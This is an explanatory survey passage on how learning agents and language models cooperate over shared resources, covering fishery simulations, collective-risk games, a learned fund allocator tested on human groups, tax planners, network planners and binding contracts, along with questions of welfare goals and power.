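In Kant-Q, an agent looks for the action it would want every agent to take, rather than the best response to what the others do. It updates its estimates only when all agents have taken the same action, so it learns how good each catch would be if everyone chose it, but never learns the profit from catching more than the others. Its learning is then equivalent to a single-agent problem, so the moving target problem disappears and the estimates provably converge.

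In practice, the agents have to explore together. If five agents each choose randomly among eight actions half the time, they will all try the same new action about once in a million visits to a state. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore gave all agents the same random numbers, so that they tried the same catches at the same time. Groups of 5 and 200 then both kept the lake productive, and every agent caught 120 tons. Q-learners that shared the average reward and explored 10% of the time came close in groups of five, averaging 113 tons per agent, though their catches were less equal. In groups of 200, Q-learners that explored 10% of the time emptied the lake in the first month, and those that explored 50% of the time kept it going for only 5.4 months on average.

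### Newer versions of the fishery

Language models have become better at conserving a shared resource when there is enough for everyone. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models in a fishery where each agent needs 7 units a month to survive. With enough fish for everyone, the lake and at least one agent lasted all twelve months in 72.5% of runs, and no agent starved in 52.5%. The rules differ from Piatti's, so the figures are only loosely comparable.

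Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them. In the plentiful lake, the share of runs without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a lake that gradually became too poor to feed all five agents, laws hardly helped, and only 2.5% of runs avoided starvation.

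The agents often proposed laws that would remove a member to save the rest, but seldom passed them. In a controlled test, voters approved a removal law 8% of the time when the preview named who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview named no victim. A single sentence of framing could raise the rate at which agents accepted their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. When the group started with a shared reserve of 100 units, agents almost stopped proposing removals, and 27.5% of runs avoided starvation.

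Instructions can matter as much when agents have no laws or conversation. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of prompting models to reason in GovSim. Agents asked to predict the others achieved a total gain of 207, while agents asked to work out a division of labour from the shared situation and their own public role achieved 400. Copies of a model tend to reason alike, so an agent that predicts its partners may learn little beyond what it was already going to do.

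### What is a cooperative habit worth?

A habit of paying one's share can be valuable. In the collective-risk game at 90% risk, a group of careful selfish players could get stuck in the equilibrium where nobody pays. Six copies of Gemini avoided it every time and earned as much as any group could. Each paid its share without needing to trust the others or predict what they would do.

But a high rate of cooperation among copies doesn't show why they cooperate. A model that understands the risk and one that always contributes an equal share behave identically at 90% risk. Only the zero-risk games and the scripted partners distinguished them. A designer who tested only copies at 90% risk would have little basis for predicting what the model would do if the stakes or its partners changed.

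Responding to incentives isn't necessarily desirable, either. In Malenfant's simple test, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped protecting its partner as soon as doing so no longer benefited Sol itself, although the team would still have gained. Fable kept paying for protection regardless of its private incentive. This helped its partner, whereas payments into a pool with no risk help no one. An experimenter can distinguish these two kinds of insensitivity to incentives only by varying the cost to the agent and the benefit to others separately.

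A fixed habit of cooperating also gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate. The cooperators in Trust-and-Split lost heavily to greedy partners, while Advantage Alignment made cooperation the more rewarding choice for new learners. The disguised prisoner's dilemma shows that ordinary training on an agent's own reward can remove this habit, even if nobody intends to make the model selfish.

### From pairs to populations

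Advantage Alignment has so far made language models reciprocal only in pairs. Its formula includes one partner's advantage, and the agent can direct help or retaliation at that partner, which it could not do with a resource such as a lake shared by several agents. Piche and colleagues acknowledge that their games don't capture the complexity of larger groups.

Kant-Q reached 200 agents with a different method, but it assumes that all of them use that method and have the same interests. If one agent always defects, the others receive no updates for the actions it never takes, and they cannot detect or punish it. The method may suit one company's fleet of identical agents better than a market where agents have different owners.

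How agents are replaced can matter as much as how they behave. Huynh and colleagues used the results of their mixed groups to calculate which model would spread if agents tended to copy those with higher earnings. Within a group, whoever pays less always earns more. Suppose that at 90% risk five players pay 20 and the sixth pays 18, so the pool misses its target. The sixth player's expected payoff is 2.2 and the others' is 2.0. By paying 18 instead of 20, the sixth player reduced its own payoff from 20 to 2.2, but the others would still tend to copy it because it earned more than they did.

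When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen because it contributed the least relative to its partners. At 90% risk, the selected groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, players could also copy members of successful groups, and selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. This shift from Qwen to Gemini occurred in populations of only seven or eight agents, but not when imitation depended only weakly on earnings or when the researchers removed certain models from the pool.

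Group size and population size are separate variables. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined strategies that three language models had written for a simpler collective-risk game. According to Huynh and colleagues, imitation of high earners drove larger groups in that study to selfish behaviour and low welfare. Huynh's calculation kept groups at six however many agents there were in total, so an equal share was always a sixth of the target.

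## Learned rules for sharing out a common fund among people

A designer can also train a rule-setter instead of the group's members, rewarding it for how well the whole group does and leaving the members to act in their own interest. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a program this way to divide a renewable fund, and tested it on people playing for money.

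### The game

Four players depend on a pool that starts at 200 units and can never exceed that level. In each round an allocator divides the pool among them. Each player keeps part of the offer and returns the rest, and whatever the players return grows by 40%:

$$R_{t+1} = \min\Big(200,\; R_t - \sum_i e_i + 1.4\sum_i c_i\Big)$$

Here R is the size of the pool, eᵢ is the offer to player i and cᵢ is the amount that player returns. An empty pool never recovers. If the allocator hands out everything, a full pool stays full as long as the players return 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what they receive. Each player then gets 50 units per round and keeps 14.3.

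The researchers compared the learned allocator with simple rules of the form

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where the returns are those of the previous round. With w = 1 everyone gets an equal share, and with w = 0 the shares are proportional to what each player returned.

Equal allocation creates the incentives of a public goods game with four members and a multiplier of 1.4. A player who returns one unit adds 1.4 to the next pool but gets only 0.35 of it back. Under proportional allocation, the player gets back the whole 1.4 while the pool is below its limit, so the common fund works like four private accounts. But a player who returns nothing even once receives nothing from then on, which Koster and colleagues compare to grim trigger. A player can also drop out by returning too little for several rounds, because players can return only whole units and someone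 offered less than 1 can no longer return anything.

### Training on simulated people

The allocator needed far more training games than real players could provide. The researchers first collected 537 games between people, played under various hand-written rules and an early version of the allocator. They used these games to train neural networks to predict how much of an offer a player would return, given the current offers, everyone's last returns, the size of the pool and the history of the game. Four of these networks then took the place of human players in the allocator's training.

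The allocator is another neural network with a memory. It receives the latest offers and returns and the size of the pool, and produces five shares, one for each of the four players and one to leave in the pool. Training adjusted the network to maximise the total that the simulated players kept over 40 rounds, and the objective did not include equality.

### How real groups fared

The first experiment had 640 new participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule. They played 40 rounds without knowing the number in advance.

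| Allocation | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games with all four still active | Gini coefficient of earnings | Chance that a group under the learned allocator earned more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal** | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 | 91% |
| **Mixed (w = 0.5)** | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 | 78% |
| **Proportional** | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 | 71% |
| **Learned** | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 | – |

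The last column is calculated from the z-values of Koster and colleagues' rank tests and compares one randomly chosen group from each condition. They also report that the learned allocator's average total was about 150% higher than that of proportional allocation. They say all four players stayed active in 55% of games, but it is unclear whether they mean all games or only those that lasted.

Inequality was low under equal and mixed allocation mostly because everyone earned little before the pool ran out. Proportional allocation sustained the pool more often, but only by losing players, sometimes until only one was left. Among the games that lasted, the more productive ones were more equal under the learned allocator but less equal under proportional allocation.

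### Strict when the pool is low, generous when it is full

The learned allocator made unequal offers when the pool was small and nearly equal ones when it was large. To test whether the pool's size caused this, the researchers gave the allocator false information about the size in games with simulated players. Its offers were more generous when the reported pool was larger.

It also punished defectors only briefly, typically withholding offers for one to five rounds before making a more generous one that gave the player enough to start contributing again. Koster and colleagues suggest that its offers encouraged players to return more, because the offers predicted returns in the same round better than they reflected returns in earlier rounds. That evidence is weaker, since a player who receives more can also return more.

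### A readable rule

A neural network is hard to explain to the people it governs. Koster and colleagues therefore went back to the simple formula and let w depend on the pool:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

The rule uses an exponent of 22 because that value gave simulated players the highest earnings. This exponent makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

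| Pool | Weight on equal shares (w) | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

If all four players have been returning 71% of a full pool and one then keeps all 50 units, 35.7 more than usual, the pool falls to 150. If the other three then return 80% of their offers, the defector gets practically nothing for two rounds and an offer of about 11 in the third, by which point the defector has lost more than the original gain. Under equal allocation, if everyone went back to returning 71%, the defector would lose only 3.6 per round and would take ten rounds to lose the gain. Under proportional allocation, the defector could never rejoin.

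The readable rule, a simple formula, captured most of what the network had learned. In a second experiment, with 40 new groups per rule, groups earned more under the readable rule and the learned allocator than under proportional allocation, with no significant difference between the first two. Earnings were most equal under the readable rule. The researchers then trained a second allocator on simulated players built from 990 games and compared it with the readable rule in 80 groups each. A group under the new allocator had about a 61% chance of earning more than a group under the readable rule, but a 76% chance of having less equal earnings.

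Players also rated the readable rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. Each group rated only the rule it had played under. The researchers explained how the readable rule worked but told the other groups only the learned allocator's goal, so part of the difference may come from the explanation.

### Planners for networks

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner that influences who plays with whom instead of sharing out a fund. Groups of 16 people played a donation game with their neighbours in a network, and the planner recommended which links to make or break. After 15 rounds, 77.7% of players cooperated under the planner (208 people in 13 groups), compared with 42.8% in networks that never changed (176 people in 11 groups) and 61.2% under an older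 method that separates cooperators from defectors.

The planner moved defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, rather than isolating them. Defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so the players' immediate earnings cannot explain why cooperation lasted. A readable version of this strategy, tested on another 224 people, worked about as well as the network.

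*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) combined the two ideas in simulation. Each individual belongs to several overlapping pools, and a planner divides each pool. In networks with a few highly connected members, proportional allocation kept cooperation at about 50% with a Gini coefficient of 0.65, while a learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% and lowered the Gini coefficient to about 0.3. Training succeeded in seven of eight runs when the planner could imitate equal allocation, proportional allocation and a rule that interpolates between them. It failed in all eight runs when the planner could imitate only the first two, and in all eight without a teacher. The simulated individuals followed a fixed formula for changing their behaviour, so the study doesn't show how people would respond.

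### Taxes that learn along with the taxed

In Koster's work, the simulated players finished training before the allocator began to learn. In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), simulated workers and a tax planner learn at the same time. The workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income. Each maximises a utility that rises with after-tax income and falls with labour. The planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the workers share the revenue equally.

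This makes the moving target problem worse, because the planner changes the workers' rewards by changing taxes while the workers are still learning. Workers that face high taxes before they have learned to earn anything may stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore gradually introduced the cost of labour, then the taxes, and kept the tax rates highly random at first so that workers learned to respond to many schedules.

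In a one-step economy, the planner learned the tax that the economist Emmanuel Saez had derived as optimal. In the larger economy with four workers, it improved on Saez's formula by 8% on a weighted sum of utilities and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. Saez assumed that workers don't affect one another, but in the larger economy a tax on the best builder also lowered the price the others could get for their wood and stone.

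The advantage was smaller with people. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that among online participants, a learned tax achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity as Saez's formula, but did better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

Later work replaces the trained networks with language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one model sets tax brackets for a population of other models with assigned personas, and the resulting welfare is similar to that under Saez's formula. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports a better social outcome than Saez's formula in its own simulation.

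### Contracts that depend on actions

A group can also do without a planner if its members can make binding agreements. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. Any agent can veto the contract, but if all accept, the transfers happen automatically.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose a contract requires anyone who defects to pay the partner 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0.5 instead of −1, which is more than the 0 from defecting. Both agents therefore cooperate, and neither pays anything. Under reward exchange at a fixed share, the transfers continue even when everyone cooperates.

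Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents observe everything and the available contracts are rich enough, every equilibrium maximises the group's total return, provided the agents would still act in their own interest after any unexpected move. However, the agent proposing the contract can take the entire gain. In the example, each agent earns 0 without a contract and 2 with one, so the proposer can demand a signing fee of almost 2 and leave its partner barely better off. The guarantee fails if several agents can make proposals, although that would seem fairer.

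The experiments tested contracts among two, four and eight agents. In Harvest, an agent that ate an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby paid the other agents. In Clean Up, the other agents paid an agent for each piece of waste it removed. Agents first learned to act under random contracts, and then learned which contracts to propose and accept. The groups did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents, except in Harvest with two agents, where the map was so large that there was hardly any dilemma.

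Contracts also help language models cooperate. *CoopEval* compared four ways of supporting cooperation in games where current models otherwise defected. The two most effective were contracts and mediation, in which players can let a third party act for them. Cooperation increased when models with higher individual payoffs became more common. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) addresses the unequal gains with a single contract, offered to all agents, that aims to be fair without reducing total welfare.

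### Someone has to choose the goal

The value of a learned rule depends on the measure it maximises. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, Saez's formula always achieved a higher weighted sum of utilities than a US-style tax, but with ten workers it often scored lower on equality multiplied by productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the learned tax's ranking also depends on the chosen welfare function. Koster's second allocator traded some equality for higher total earnings, in line with its objective.

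One option is to let the people affected choose the rule. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a rule to win a majority of players' votes in a public goods game, where one player could start with more money than the other three. The resulting rule rewarded players for the share of their own money they contributed, and gave little back to those who contributed less than about half of it. It won more votes than the researchers' own rules. But a majority vote is also a welfare measure. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn that it can override legitimate minority interests, and that somebody still has to decide who votes.

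### Simulated people and real ones

A rule trained on simulated people may exploit behaviour that real people don't show. The simulation also has to predict how people will behave under a new rule, using data from people living under the old ones. To address this, Tacchetti and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers try the new rule on people, retrain the simulated players on the results, and repeat. In one study that began with random rules, about seven cycles produced a rule more popular than strong human designs.

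The best check on the simulation is a test on new people, and Koster and colleagues ran one. Their simulated players correctly predicted how groups would do under the readable rule, although the training data contained no games played under it. This supports the simulation for this game. However, all the participants came from the UK and the US, and the researchers collected no data on age, gender or other characteristics that might make a difference.

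### Learning to game the rule

People may find weaknesses in a learned rule that simulated players never exposed. In the AI Economist, high earners learned to move income between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates. The planner's tax still achieved higher welfare than the other taxes, probably in part because the planner had trained against workers that could adapt in this way. Koster's allocator had no such training, since its simulated players imitated people with little experience of the game.

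In a fourth experiment, eighty groups played three games in a row, half under the second learned allocator and half under proportional allocation. The instructions explained how much everyone could sustainably keep. The chance that a group under the learned allocator earned more than one under proportional allocation rose from 64% in the first game to 82% in the second and 89% in the third. Earnings grew under the learned allocator and fell under proportional allocation. Players did not learn to defeat the allocator within about 80 rounds, though people who live under a rule for years have more time to do so and more to gain.

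A player could work out from the readable rule's formula that offers don't depend on past returns when the pool is full, which is a weakness. If three players return 95% of what they get, they keep the pool full, and the fourth can take 50 units every round while they keep 2.4 each. The rule penalizes free riding only once the others stop making up for it. People who know that their choices will train a future rule could also behave strategically during data collection, and Tacchetti and colleagues concede that protection against this isn't guaranteed.

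### Power and information

Koster's allocator controls the pool, so players can take only what it offers them, unlike agents in an orchard or people fishing a lake. It also observes exactly what each player returns. Zheng's planner can't observe workers' skill, but it observes all of their income, whereas real tax authorities have to deal with evasion. Contracts need less central power, but somebody still has to observe the relevant actions and enforce the payments, and Christoffersen and colleagues had to design the possible terms by hand for each game.

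There are ways to limit the allocator's power. In McKee and colleagues' experiment, the planner could only recommend changes, and participants were free to refuse each one. A formal contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it. If the allocator uses a readable rule, people can check whether it has followed the rule and argue about whether they want it, which is hard to do with a neural network. These limits do not settle who may introduce such a system, and McKee's participants had no say in what the planner was trained to achieve. Tacchetti and colleagues add that votes and ratings leave out the deliberation, institutions and representatives that democratic decisions also depend on. They describe the research as a proof of concept that is not ready for use in public policy.
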